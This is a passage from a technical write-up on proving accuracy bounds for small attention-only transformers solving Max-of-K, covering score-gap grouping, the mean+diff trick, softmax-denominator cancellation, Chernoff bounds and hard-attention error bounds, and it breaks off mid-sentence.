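The proof handles each combination of a maximum $m$, a last token $q$ and a number $c$ of positions that do not hold the maximum. Let $a(t)$ be the score of token $t$ when the last token is $q$. The smallest lead that the maximum can have over the group is

$$\delta = a(m) - \max_{t \le m-g} a(t).$$

From $\delta$ and $c$ the proof computes $w$, the smallest total attention weight that the copies of the maximum can receive. Every logit difference is then at most

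$$D + P + w\,V_m + (1-w)\,V_{\mathrm{low}}.$$

- $D$ is the largest difference between any two logits in the direct path for this last token.
- $P$ is the worst contribution from the position-dependent part of the OV circuit, which is small in these models.
- $V_m$ is the OV circuit's nearest wrong logit minus its correct logit when it copies the maximum, and is normally negative.
- $V_{\mathrm{low}}$ is the largest difference between any two logits that the OV circuit produces from a token in the group.

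If the sum is negative, the model is right on every sequence the combination covers, and the proof counts them all as correct. Otherwise it counts them all as wrong. If the last token is not the maximum, it must also lie at least $g$ below the maximum, and the bound then treats it like any other low token.

The method uses token order only to choose which tokens to group, and the theorem does not assume that scores rise with token size. The computation finds the highest score in each group from the model's actual table, by keeping a running maximum as it moves up through the tokens. If the scores rise steadily, this maximum is the score of the largest token in the group. If a smaller token has an unusually high score, $\delta$ shrinks and the bound gets looser but stays valid.

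### Sequences with a close runner-up

If any token other than the maximum lies less than $g$ below it, the proof counts the sequence as wrong without examining it. A short calculation shows that a uniform gap keeps almost exactly $((65-g)/64)^4$ of all Max-of-4 inputs, which is every input for $g = 1$, 94% for $g = 2$, 88% for $g = 3$ and 77% for $g = 5$. Longer sequences are more likely to contain a close runner-up, so a larger share is excluded. With twenty tokens, a gap of 2 excludes 27% of inputs.

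A small gap excludes few sequences but makes the bound harder to prove, because the group includes tokens that get noticeable attention. Gross and colleagues therefore allow a different gap for each combination of maximum, last token and $c$. Finding good gaps can take a long time, and the most direct search takes longer than brute force. But the proof doesn't include the search. It only has to store the table of gaps and verify the bound for each entry. In the model examined most closely, the gaps needed for the model to answer correctly are typically between 1 and 5, and relying on them excludes about 6.9% of sequences.

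The published pseudocode may also undercount the sequences it certifies. There are $m-g+1$ tokens at least $g$ below $m$, namely $0, 1, \dots, m-g$, but the formula for the number of certified sequences uses $m-g$. The undercount cannot make the theorem false. But if the code counts the same way, the bound for Max-of-4 could not exceed about 95.4%, even with a gap of 1 everywhere.

### The worst order of two tokens

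The proof also has to cover every order of the tokens, because a token's position slightly changes its score. With three distinct tokens, the worst order can be hard to predict. Moving a mildly harmful token to a more attended position may do the most damage by drawing attention away from the correct token. Treating the last token like the other low tokens leaves only two kinds of token, which makes the problem much simpler.

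Let $v$ be a token's contribution to a logit difference, so that high values are bad, and let $b_i$ be the part of the score that comes from position $i$. Lemma 13 of Gross and colleagues describes what happens to the weighted average $s$ of these values when the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ trade places:

$$\mathrm{sign}(s_{\mathrm{swapped}} - s) = -\,\mathrm{sign}(b_i-b_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i-v_j),$$

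where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the values before the swap. In words, the average gets worse exactly when the more harmful token moves to the more attended position. The tokens' own scores do not appear in the formula.

The reason is that, with two kinds of token, the average depends only on how the attention divides between them. If the correct token leads by $\delta$, its total weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{\delta}B_c}{e^{\delta}B_c + B_o},$$

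where $B_c$ is the sum of $e^{b_i}$ over the positions that hold the correct token and $B_o$ is the same sum over the other positions. Moving the correct token to a less attended position lowers $B_c$ and raises $B_o$ by the same amount, so $w$ falls. Theorem 14 follows: the worst order gives the least attended positions to the correct token. The proof can sort the positions once for each last token instead of trying every order. The last position is an exception, since its token is already fixed.

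Suppose the correct token appears once and another token fills the other three positions. The correct token's score is 2.4 higher before the four positions add −0.3, 0, 0 and 0.3 to the scores. The correct token's weight is 0.71 in the worst position and 0.84 in the best, and the proof uses 0.71.

### Taking the worst value and the worst score separately

The bound takes $V_{\mathrm{low}}$ from the token in the group with the most harmful OV output and $\delta$ from the token with the highest score, which may be a different token. Theorem 15 shows that the bound is still valid when these are combined, and also when the worst positional contribution is then added.

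In the following example, a sequence contains the maximum once, in the last position, and three copies of the same third token. Scores rise by 1.2 per step, the maximum contributes −7 to a logit difference, and the direct path contributes nothing.

| Third token | Lead of the maximum | Total weight on third token | Value of third token | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the maximum | 2.4 | 0.214 | 5 | −4.4 |
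| 3 below | 3.6 | 0.076 | 20 | −5.0 |
| 5 below | 6.0 | 0.007 | 43 | −6.6 |
| Worst weight with worst value | 2.4 | 0.214 | 43 | +3.7 |

The model is right in all three real cases, by a margin of at least 4.4. The last row combines one token's score with another token's value. No real token has both, but this combination makes the proof reject the whole group. Raising the gap from 2 to 3 removes the first token. The worst remaining combination has a weight of 0.076 and a value of 43, which gives −3.2, so the proof succeeds. But the proof now counts every sequence with a runner-up two steps below the maximum as wrong, including the one in the first row.

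Keeping each value with its own score would avoid this loss, but the proof would again have to go through combinations of three tokens, because the attention on a third token also depends on the last token and the maximum. To share more work, the proof also uses a single $V_{\mathrm{low}}$ for all last tokens with the same maximum and the same $c$. It computes this value over the largest group that any of them requires, which may include tokens closer to the maximum than the current gap allows. This should lose little when the scores, and therefore the suitable gaps, barely depend on the last token.

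### The mean+diff trick

A similar loss occurs when the proof adds the direct path to the attention head's contribution, because $D$ may come from one wrong output and $V_m$ from another. Checking each output exactly would again require a cubic number of calculations, one for each combination of last token, maximum and output.

The direct path in the closely examined model mostly adds the same bias towards larger numbers whatever the last token is. In other words, it varies a lot between outputs and much less between last tokens. The mean+diff trick separates the two kinds of variation. Let $f(q,y)$ be the direct path's contribution to output $y$, let $h(m,y)$ be the attention head's contribution, and let $\bar f(y)$ be the average of $f(q,y)$ over all last tokens. Then

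$$\max_y\,[f(q,y)+h(m,y)] \;\le\; \max_y\,[\bar f(y)+h(m,y)] + \max_y\,[f(q,y)-\bar f(y)].$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$ and the second doesn't depend on $m$, so the proof can compute a table of each and then add two numbers for every pair. A small example has one maximum, two possible last tokens and two wrong outputs, and ignores the effect of the direct path on the correct logit.

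| Contribution | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, last token 1 | 4 | −4 |
| Direct path, last token 2 | 5 | −2 |
| Average direct path | 4.5 | −3 |
| Attention head | −9 | −1 |

The true worst cases are −5 for last token 1 and −3 for last token 2. Maximising the direct path and the attention head separately gives bounds of $4 - 1 = 3$ and $5 - 1 = 4$, so neither case passes. With the trick, the average direct path plus the attention head is −4.5 for A and −4 for B, so its maximum is −4. Adding the largest remainder, which is −0.5 for last token 1 and 1 for last token 2, gives bounds of −4.5 and −3. Both are negative, so both cases pass, and the bound for last token 2 is exact.

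Gross and colleagues state the inequality with a further maximum over $q$ and $m$ on both sides. The trick is unnecessary in that form, because one could get the exact answer with about the same amount of computation by adding the largest $f(q,y)$ and the largest $h(m,y)$ for each output. The trick is useful because the proof needs a separate result for each pair of last token and maximum.

The bound exceeds the true value by at most twice the largest deviation from the average. If the direct path varied strongly with the last token, this method could give a looser bound than separate maximisation. Any function of $y$ alone could replace the average and still give a valid bound. Gross and colleagues treat the attention weight on the maximum in the same way, averaging it over last tokens and bounding the remainder separately.

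The effect on Max-of-4 is large. Over the 151 models, the sub-cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of 0.702 ± 0.033 with the trick and 0.349 ± 0.080 without it, where the second number is the standard deviation between models. Both versions take about $2^{21}$ operations. (The slide deck gives about 55% for its sub-cubic proof, which lies between the two.)

### Fewer cases against a weaker bound

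Gross and colleagues also trained 151 models for each of four larger versions of the task. The table gives the average certified accuracy and the estimated number of operations, which they round to the nearest power of two.

| Task | Cubic proof | Sub-cubic proof | Sub-cubic without mean+diff | Operations, cubic | Operations, sub-cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-of-4, 64 tokens | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.349 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{21}$ |
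| Max-of-5, 64 tokens | 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.405 | $2^{26}$ | $2^{22}$ |
| Max-of-10, 64 tokens | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.539 | $2^{28}$ | $2^{23}$ |
| Max-of-10, 128 tokens | 0.882 | 0.622 | 0.390 | $2^{31}$ | $2^{24}$ |
| Max-of-20, 64 tokens | 0.884 | 0.561 | 0.486 | $2^{29}$ | $2^{24}$ |

On Max-of-4, grouping reduces the computation by a factor of 16 and lowers the certified accuracy by 25 percentage points. The reduction is not worth the lost accuracy at such a small scale, since the cubic proof takes less than two minutes even on Max-of-20. By comparison, moving from brute force to the cubic proof on Max-of-4 reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the certified accuracy by less than five percentage points.

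The case for grouping depends on larger vocabularies. With $v$ tokens, sequence length $k$ and vector width $d$, the cubic proof takes on the order of $v^3k^2$ operations and the sub-cubic proof on the order of $v^2k^2 + v^2d$. If $k$ and $d$ stay fixed, the saving grows in proportion to the vocabulary. On Max-of-10, doubling the vocabulary raised the saving from a factor of 32 to 128. The sub-cubic bound fell from 0.674 to 0.622, and the cubic bound fell by slightly less.

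Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from combining worst cases that do not occur together. Using a gap of six or seven everywhere and certifying everything else would give roughly the average bound on Max-of-4, which is 0.702. The closely examined model typically needs gaps of only 1 to 5. It excludes 6.9% of sequences, far below the average loss of about 30 points, although comparing one model with an average is rough.

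Gross and colleagues sketch, but have not implemented, a way to recover some of the excluded sequences without returning to cubic time. The proof would store the worst logit contribution for each pair of a maximum and a lower token, with separate entries for tokens inside and outside the gap. It would also store the score differences between neighbouring tokens.

### Other retrieval tasks

Gross and colleagues write that their theorems about worst-case sequences apply much more generally, to tasks in which a model retrieves one element of its input. They report no experiment that tests this, and the additional models in the table all solve the same task.

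Lemma 13 and Theorems 14 and 15 carry over to any one-layer attention-only model with the same structure, because they hold for arbitrary tables of scores and values and do not refer to the size of a number. The gap grouping also requires an order of tokens in which the score rises and which is nearly the same for every last token. If the trained model uses such an order, the grouping also applies to finding the minimum of a list or the item with the highest fixed priority.

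It is less clear what happens when the last token determines which element to retrieve, as when a model looks up the entry for a given name. The highest-scoring token changes with the last token, so no single order works. A proof could sort the tokens by score separately for each last token and group those that score far enough below the target. Sorting would keep the amount of computation close to quadratic in the vocabulary size. But the proof could share less work between last tokens, and averaging over them would probably help much less, because the mean+diff trick works well only when the variation between them is small.

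Retrieval that takes more than one layer is even harder. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. An earlier layer marks each position with the token before it, so a score depends on at least the current token and the token before the attended position. A table with one score per token is therefore no longer enough. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues list induction heads as a toy model for the open problem of keeping the computation a proof requires from growing exponentially with the number of layers.

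## Removing the softmax denominator when only the winning output matters

The sub-cubic proof loses accuracy because it bounds attention weights and values separately. A proof about accuracy only needs to establish whether each logit difference is negative. This doesn't require the attention weights, since one can determine the sign without dividing by the softmax denominator.

Fix a wrong output. Let $c$ be the direct path's contribution to its logit difference, and let $v_i$ be the OV circuit's contribution when the head attends only to position $i$. Because the weights sum to one, $c$ can move inside the weighted average:

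$$\Delta = c + \sum_i w_i v_i = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}(v_i + c)}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so $\Delta$ is negative exactly when

$$\sum_i e^{s_i}(v_i + c) < 0.$$

The model is right when this holds for every wrong output. Multiplying all the terms by the same positive number doesn't change whether it holds, so one can scale them to make the largest exponential 1.

In the previous section's grouping example, where the maximum contributed −7, the proof rejected a whole group because it combined the worst weight with the worst value. In the new form, one copy of a lower token contributes $e^{-2.4} \times 5 \approx 0.45$, $e^{-3.6} \times 20 \approx 0.55$ or $e^{-6} \times 43 \approx 0.11$. Three copies of the worst token raise the sum only to about −5.4, so the whole group passes, including sequences that mix the three tokens.

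### The worst token at each position

In the Max-of-K models, the score at a position depends only on the position, its token and the last token. So once the last token, the maximum and the wrong output are fixed, each term $e^{s_i}(v_i + c)$ depends only on position $i$ and its token. An attention weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions.

When the positions that hold the maximum are fixed and every other position except the last can hold any token from some list, the largest possible sum is found by adding the largest term at each position. This result is exact because the positions can all take their worst tokens at once. If the largest sum is negative for every wrong output, the model is right on the whole set. If it is zero or positive for some wrong output, the model fails on at least one sequence.

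In a small example, the maximum is in the last position and two free slots can each hold token A or token B. The exponentials are 10 for the maximum, 4 for A and 1 for B, and the values are −8, 3 and 16 respectively. The table gives the sum and the true logit difference for two sizes of the direct path.

| Free slots | Denominator | Sum, $c = 1$ | $\Delta$, $c = 1$ | Sum, $c = 3.5$ | $\Delta$, $c = 3.5$ |
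|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 18 | −38 | −2.11 | 7 | 0.39 |
| A, B | 15 | −37 | −2.47 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| B, B | 12 | −36 | −3.00 | −6 | −0.50 |

With $c = 1$, the terms are −70 for the maximum, 16 for A and 17 for B. The largest sum is $-70 + 17 + 17 = -36$, so every sequence passes. With $c = 3.5$, the terms become −45, 26 and 19.5, and two copies of A bring the sum to 7. The direct path therefore affects which token is worst, even though it doesn't affect attention.

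This form also gives a short explanation of why the worst sequence in these models contains so few distinct tokens. If we ignore the small position-dependent part of the OV circuit, the term for token $t$ at position $i$ is

$$e^{b_i}\,e^{a(t)}\,(v(t) + c),$$

where $a(t)$ and $b_i$ are again the token's and the position's parts of the score. The factor $e^{b_i}$ is positive and the same for every token, so the same token is worst at every free position. The worst sequence is then a pure sequence, with at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the last token and one other. Gross and colleagues prove a stronger result about the size of the weighted average and not only its sign. They also multiply through by positive denominators when they compare two sequences in their proofs, but their cubic computation still evaluates softmax for each case.

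The per-position test needs a term for every combination of last token, maximum, lower token and wrong output. With 64 tokens there are about 5.5 million combinations, and the number grows with the fourth power of the vocabulary size, so the test as it stands scales worse with vocabulary than the cubic proof. But it scales well with sequence length. Max-of-20 has the same 5.5 million combinations but about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ possible sequences. Choosing the worst output in advance for each pair of maximum and lower token would remove one factor of the vocabulary size, but it would loosen the bound because different positions could then use different wrong outputs.

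If the tokens in a sequence must all differ, they can't be chosen independently at each position. The sum of the largest terms at each position may use one token several times, so it is only an upper bound. Finding the exact worst case means giving each position a different token so that the total is as large as possible. This is an assignment problem, which can be solved efficiently.

### Finding the largest logit difference

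With $c = 1$, two copies of B give the largest sum in the table, but two copies of A give the largest logit difference. A's larger exponentials increase the denominator, which brings a negative ratio closer to zero. To find the largest logit difference, one can compare $\Delta$ with thresholds other than zero. $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$ exactly when

$$\sum_i e^{s_i}(v_i + c - \delta) > 0,$$

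and the left side is again a sum of separate terms.

This is an instance of fractional programming, the optimisation of ratios. *An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems* (Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno, 1992) studies ratios of two linear functions of variables that are each 0 or 1, with a positive denominator. Choosing one token per position fits this form, with a variable for each token at each position. The paper minimises the ratio, but negating the numerator converts between minimisation and maximisation. The sign of the best value of the linear problem shows whether the best ratio is above, at or below $\delta$.

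Dinkelbach's algorithm, from *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* (1967), solves the linear problem, computes the actual ratio of the solution, and uses that ratio as the next threshold $\delta$. It repeats these steps until the linear optimum is zero. In the example with $c = 1$, starting from $\delta = 0$ gives two copies of B, whose ratio is −3. Setting $\delta = -3$ gives two copies of A, whose ratio is about −2.11. With that ratio as the threshold, the optimum is zero, so the largest logit difference is about −2.11.

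Matsui and colleagues prove that with integer coefficients, the number of rounds grows at most with the logarithm of the product of the number of variables and the largest coefficient. Exponentials of attention scores are not integers, so the result doesn't apply directly. But a proof needs only the final threshold and a check that no sequence exceeds it, so it doesn't need a bound on the number of rounds.

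### Counting the sequences that fail

An exact worst case can still give a poor accuracy bound. Suppose a sequence contains one 63 and many 62s. If the score rises by the average step from 62 to 63, the 63 gets about 3.44 times the attention of a single 62. If copying 62 also favours the output 62 as strongly as copying 63 favours 63, and the direct path adds nothing, it takes four 62s to change the answer. A twenty-token sequence with nineteen 62s and one 63 therefore fails by a wide margin. Random sampling would produce such a sequence with a probability of only about $1.5 \times 10^{-35}$, but a worst-case test would reject any set of sequences that included it, even if the model answered all the others correctly.

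To prove a bound on accuracy, it is enough to show that such sequences are rare. A trained model may depend on a property that nearly all inputs have, such as not containing too many copies of the runner-up. A proof can show that the model is right whenever the property holds, then bound the probability that the property fails.

For one wrong output, the sum already gives a suitable property. If each pair of position and token has a 0-or-1 variable recording whether the position holds that token, then $\sum_i e^{s_i}(v_i + c) = 0$ defines a hyperplane in the space of these variables. The wrong output ties or wins on exactly the sequences that lie on the hyperplane or on its positive side. Counting these sequences exactly can be hard, but a Chernoff bound gives an upper limit on their share.

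To derive it, fix the maximum $m$, the last token, the wrong output and the positions that hold the maximum. Fixing the last token also fixes $c$. Let $F$ be the sum of the terms from the fixed positions and $X_i$ the term from free position $i$. If all inputs are equally likely, the free tokens are independent and each is equally likely to be any of the $m$ tokens below the maximum. Take any $\lambda > 0$. When $F + \sum_i X_i \ge 0$, the quantity $e^{\lambda(F + \sum_i X_i)}$ is at least 1, and otherwise it is still positive. The probability of failure is therefore at most its average:

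$$\Pr\Big[F + \sum_i X_i \ge 0\Big] \;\le\; e^{\lambda F}\prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X_i}\big].$$

Because the factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, each taken over only $m$ tokens. Every positive $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so an optimizer can search for a good value, and the proof only needs to include the value it finds.

By a union bound, the probability that any wrong output ties or wins is at most the sum of the bounds for each wrong output. This bound is only slightly loose when a sequence rarely has more than one wrong output that could win. The remaining step is to average the sum over the positions of the maximum, the last tokens and the maxima, weighted by their known probabilities, and subtract the result from 1. On Max-of-20, there are $2^{19}$ possible arrangements of the maximum across the positions other than the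 last, so a practical version would bound the small effect of position and track only the number of copies of the maximum.

A calculation with the average table entries shows how much this can gain. Suppose the last of twenty tokens is a 63 and the other nineteen are random tokens between 0 and 62. In this calculation, attending to a token raises its own logit by 21.68 relative to the others, and position and the direct path have no effect. Output 62 then has the largest logit only if the sequence contains at least four 62s.

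| Method | Share of these sequences certified |
|---|---|
| Exact count | 99.98% |
| Chernoff bound with union bound | 99.6% |
| Worst case over all tokens at least 3 below the maximum | 54% |

The Chernoff bound puts the failure probability at about 0.4%, roughly twenty times the true value, but this lowers the accuracy bound very little. The union bound adds almost nothing, since the output 61 needs at least twelve 61s to win and lower outputs can't win. The worst-case method needs a gap of 3 because nineteen 61s would also produce a wrong answer, so it excludes every sequence that contains a 61 or a 62. These numbers use averages from Max-of-4 models, so they don't certify any trained Max-of-20 model. Real tables are less regular, and the loss from the union bound could be larger.

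The probabilities come from the stated input distribution, so the result is still a theorem. It bounds average accuracy on that distribution, not accuracy on inputs chosen by an adversary. It also assumes that tokens are independent, which is reasonable for random integers but not for ordinary text. On short sequences, listing the failures directly may be easier.

### When the size of the output matters

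The sign of a logit difference determines accuracy but not log-loss, the usual training objective. For one input, Gross and colleagues write the log-loss as

$$\log\Big(\sum_y e^{\Delta_y}\Big),$$

where the sum includes the correct output, whose difference is zero. In the two-slot example with $c = 1$, two copies of A and two copies of B both give the right answer, but their losses are about 0.114 and 0.049 if there is only one wrong output. A bound on log-loss therefore has to keep the denominator or use the threshold method above. According to Gross and colleagues, the logit differences that their cubic proof already computes are sufficient for this. Their sub-cubic proof would also need a bound on the loss for sequences with a close runner-up, which it currently just counts as wrong.

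Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, estimates the average probability that a Max-of-10 model assigns to the right answer. This probability depends on the size of the logit differences, so the attention denominator doesn't cancel. Wu approximates the distribution of each quantity by the averages of ten equally likely bins. For the denominator, he combines the distributions of ten exponentials as if they were independent, and he makes similar assumptions later in the calculation. On a heavily trained model, the estimate was 0.99992 and the measured value was 0.99990. On 100 copies with random noise added to their weights, the estimate was on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Because the method can overestimate performance, it doesn't provide a proof. The Chernoff argument also uses independence, but only between input tokens, where the input distribution guarantees it.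 Wu's test inputs contain no repeated tokens, so the failure with many 62s can't occur in them.

Cancellation also requires a single denominator for the whole logit difference. With two attention heads in the same layer, the difference has the form $c + N_1/Z_1 + N_2/Z_2$. Multiplying by $Z_1Z_2$ still preserves the sign, but the resulting terms involve pairs of positions, and the worst token at one position can depend on the token at another. Cancellation also fails when the head's output feeds into an MLP or another attention layer, because multiplying that output by a positive number can change what the later layer does. The scale of a final LayerNorm just before the logits can still be dropped, because it is also a positive factor common to all the logits.

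If the denominator cannot be removed, it may still vary little. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) studies six first-layer heads of GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which tokens they attend to. It approximates each exponential score as a product of a positional factor and a token factor, and scales the positional factors $p_i$ to sum to one. The denominator is then a weighted average of token factors. If the earlier tokens are independent draws from one distribution, concentration inequalities bound how much this average is likely to differ from its mean. The bound depends on $\sum_i p_i^2$ and on how much the token factors vary. The sum of squares is 0.002 when attention is spread evenly over 500 positions, and 1 when a head always attends to one position.

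Gibson treats the denominators as constants, measured on a single calibration text, and uses them to find neurons that respond to the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. This is not a proof, because it relies on several approximations. Splitting the scores into position and token parts typically moves about 5% of the attention to other positions on the texts he tested, and he doesn't bound this error over all texts. Real tokens are also not independent, and programming text gives unusual denominators for two of the heads, which Gibson attributes to its unusual density of common words such as "the".

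## Treating attention as a hard choice, with an error bound from the score gap

When one position gets nearly all the attention, the head's output is close to that position's value, so the softmax denominator hardly matters. A proof can then treat the head as if it attended only to the highest-scoring position, an idealisation theorists call hard attention, and add an error term for the small weights on the other positions. This approach bounds the output itself, not only the sign of a logit difference, so it still works when the output feeds into another layer.

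### The bound

Suppose the highest of $n$ scores exceeds each of the others by at least $\gamma$. Each competitor then gets at most $e^{-\gamma}$ times the top position's weight, so the total weight $\eta$ of the $n-1$ competitors satisfies

$$\eta \;\le\; \frac{(n-1)e^{-\gamma}}{1+(n-1)e^{-\gamma}}.$$

The two sides are equal when every competitor is exactly $\gamma$ below the top.

Let $v_*$ be the value at the top position and $o$ the head's output. Because the weights sum to one,

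$$o - v_* = \sum_{i \ne *} w_i\,(v_i - v_*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad |o - v_*| \;\le\; \eta\,\max_i |v_i - v_*|.$$

Only differences between values appear here, so adding a constant to every value doesn't loosen the bound, as it did with separate weight ranges.

In the earlier example with scores of 2, 0 and 0, each uncertain by 0.5, the gap is at least 1 and $\eta$ is at most 0.424. With values of −1, 1 and 1, the output is at most $-1 + 2 \times 0.424 \approx -0.152$, which is the exact worst case. With values of −1, 0 and 1, the bound is still −0.152, although the true worst case is −0.364. The bound is loose here because it puts all the remaining weight on the most harmful value, 1.

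A proof about accuracy needs a condition on the gap. Fix a wrong output and let $c$ again be the direct path's contribution to its logit difference. Let $m = -(c + v_*)$ be the margin by which the right output would win if the head attended only to the top position. Let $h = c + v_{\max}$ be the margin by which the wrong output would win if the head attended only to the most harmful competitor. If $m$ is positive and $h$ is not, the wrong output cannot win however the attention is divided. If both are positive, the logit difference is negative whenever

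$$\gamma \;>\; \log\frac{(n-1)\,h}{m}.$$

The model is right when one of these conditions holds for every wrong output. Doubling the number of competitors adds only 0.69 to the required gap.

### Copies of the winning token, and ties

If $k$ positions hold the winning token, and every other position scores at least $\gamma$ below the lowest-scoring copy, the weight on the other positions is at most

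$$\frac{(n-k)e^{-\gamma}}{k+(n-k)e^{-\gamma}}.$$

In the Max-of-4 models, if the maximum appears twice and the other two tokens score one average step lower, those two tokens get at most 22.5% of the attention. This is about half of what three such tokens get when the maximum appears only once.

It doesn't matter how the copies of a token share attention, provided they all have the same value. Gross and colleagues found that the position-dependent part of the scores averages about 0.31 in size, so two copies can have noticeably different scores. A difference of 0.6 would split the attention between them about 65 to 35, but both copies raise the same logit.

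Ties between tokens with different values are harder to handle, and theorists use two conventions for them. Unique-hard attention picks one of the tied positions, usually the leftmost or rightmost. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among all the tied positions, as softmax does when the tie is exact and all other scores are much lower.

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap so that every score either equals the maximum or lies at least $\gamma$ below it. Weights chosen by hand can satisfy this definition with a large $\gamma$. Trained weights rarely give two different tokens exactly equal scores, but they can give them nearly equal ones. The gap is then tiny and the error bound is too loose to be useful, so a proof has to evaluate softmax exactly in such cases, as the cubic proof does.

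### How much of Max-of-4 the method covers

The table uses the average entries of the Max-of-4 models. The sequence contains the maximum once and three copies of one lower token. The logit difference is for the output that matches the lower token. The last column gives the share of all inputs in which every token other than the maximum is at least as far below the maximum as this lower token is.

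| Steps below the maximum | Score gap | Weight on the maximum | Logit difference from attention | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.534 | −1.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.47 | 0.798 | −12.9 | 94% |
| 3 | 3.71 | 0.931 | −18.7 | 88% |
| 4 | 4.94 | 0.979 | −20.8 | 83% |
| 5 | 6.18 | 0.994 | −21.4 | 77% |

A true hard choice would give −21.68. The first row is the earlier case of three 12s and one 13, where the approximation fails and the direct path could change the sign. When the smaller numbers are two or more steps below the largest, the direct path is too small to change the sign.

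With these averages, the condition on the sign covers 94% of inputs. A proof that required 99% of the attention to be on the maximum would need a gap of 5.69, or five steps, and would cover only 77%, an unnecessary loss of coverage when only the answer matters.

Actual table entries are less favourable than the averages. For the model examined closely, $m = 7$ and $h = 43$ without the direct path, so three competitors require a gap of $\log(3 \times 43/7) \approx 2.9$, which still takes three steps. If the direct path lowers $m$ by 5 and raises $h$ by 5, the required gap is about 4.3, which takes four steps and reduces the coverage to 83%.

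Many of the inputs that the method misses are easy for the model. In the sequence 10, 11, 12, 13, only one competitor is one step below the maximum, but the bound treats all three as one step below. When the tokens all differ, the competitors are at least one, two, three and more steps below the maximum, so their weights relative to it are at most 0.291, 0.084, 0.025 and so on. This geometric series sums to less than 0.41 however many competitors there are, so the maximum always gets at least 71% of the attention, and attention contributes −10.9 or less to every logit difference. With average table entries, this proves the model's answer correct for every sequence of distinct tokens. Such sequences make up 91% of Max-of-4 inputs.

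### Hard attention in expressivity theory

Expressivity theory is about which computations a transformer can perform in principle. Its proofs often construct a transformer with hand-chosen weights. It is easier to design an algorithm for hard attention, where a head retrieves exactly one value, and then use the score gap to show that softmax comes close enough.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects many such constructions. To bound the error, it cites a 2022 result by Edelman and colleagues that the absolute differences between the hard and soft weights sum to at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$. The exact sum is $2\eta$, so this is a slightly looser form of the bound above.

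A common construction is a lookup, in which each position retrieves the value stored at another position. The score gap depends on how the vectors encode positions.

| Encoding of positions | Vector width for inputs up to length $N$ | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| A separate coordinate for each position | proportional to $N$ | 1 |
| Random, almost orthogonal vectors | proportional to $\log N$ | $1-2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed overlap |
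| The position and its square | constant | 1 |
| A vector normalized by LayerNorm | constant | shrinks with length |

When the head should attend to position $q$, the third encoding gives position $j$ the score $2qj - j^2 = q^2 - (j-q)^2$. The score is highest at $j = q$ and drops by the square of the distance from $q$, so it is 1 lower at the neighbouring positions.

When each position has its own coordinate, all the other scores are exactly 1 below the top score. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the right position then gets only about 0.27% of the attention. To sharpen the attention, the constructions divide all the scores by a small number $\tau$, called the temperature, which widens the gap from $\gamma$ to $\gamma/\tau$.

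In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues show that if the stored values are 0 or 1, setting $\tau = \gamma/\log 8N$ keeps the error at or below 1/4. For 1,000 tokens, this widens the gap to about 9.0. With the bound in terms of value differences, a slightly smaller gap of $\log 3(N-1)$, or about 8.0, is enough.

A small ReLU network can then remove the error completely. The 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues uses

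$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac14\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac34\right),$$

which returns 0 for any input up to 1/4 and 1 for any input from 3/4 upwards. The next layer therefore receives an exact 0 or 1, and errors don't build up from layer to layer. A trained network may have no such rounding step, in which case the error carries over into the next layer's scores.

Limited precision can also produce an exact hard choice. In 32-bit floating point, $e^{-\gamma}$ rounds to zero once $\gamma$ exceeds about 104, so softmax gives the competitors no weight. The scores in the Max-of-4 models vary by only about 78, so this doesn't happen there.

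The factor $n$ disappears from the bound if the scores keep falling with distance from the top position. Yang and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that if the score falls by at least $\gamma$ with each further position, the error is at most $4e^{-\gamma}v_{\max}$ for inputs of any length, where $v_{\max}$ is here the largest absolute value. The proof sums a geometric series, as in the case of distinct tokens, but over positions on both sides of the top one.

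They use this pattern to break ties. Suppose each score either equals the maximum or is at least 1 lower. Adding $j/2n$ to the score at position $j$ makes the rightmost of the tied positions score highest, and is too small to lift a lower score above them. Multiplying all the scores by $2\gamma n$ then makes them drop by at least $\gamma$ for each position away from the new maximum. The disadvantage is that the scores must grow in proportion to the input length.

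If a network's intermediate values can be any real numbers, rounding cannot remove the errors. For this general case, Yang and colleagues prove that softmax can still imitate average-hard attention with a temperature not much lower than the gap. The factor $1/\tau$ has to grow no faster than

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{n\,x_{\max}}{\gamma},$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the largest absolute entry of the input vectors, or 1 if that is larger. The hidden constant grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the result doesn't give useful numbers for a particular deep network.

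The gap $\gamma$ also often shrinks as the input gets longer. Yang and colleagues list published constructions with gaps of about $1/n$ for a simple memory task, $1/n^2$ for repeated induction-head lookups, and $1/n^3$ for a programming language that describes functions from strings to strings. Their own construction for induction heads uses a temperature of $1/n$, which multiplies the scores by 1,000 for a 1,000-token input.

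### Longer inputs need larger gaps

Standard softmax attention uses the same temperature for every input length. If a head's scores stay within a fixed range, a long enough input will therefore spread its attention thin. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proves that when all the scores lie between $-A$ and $A$, no position can get more than

$$\frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

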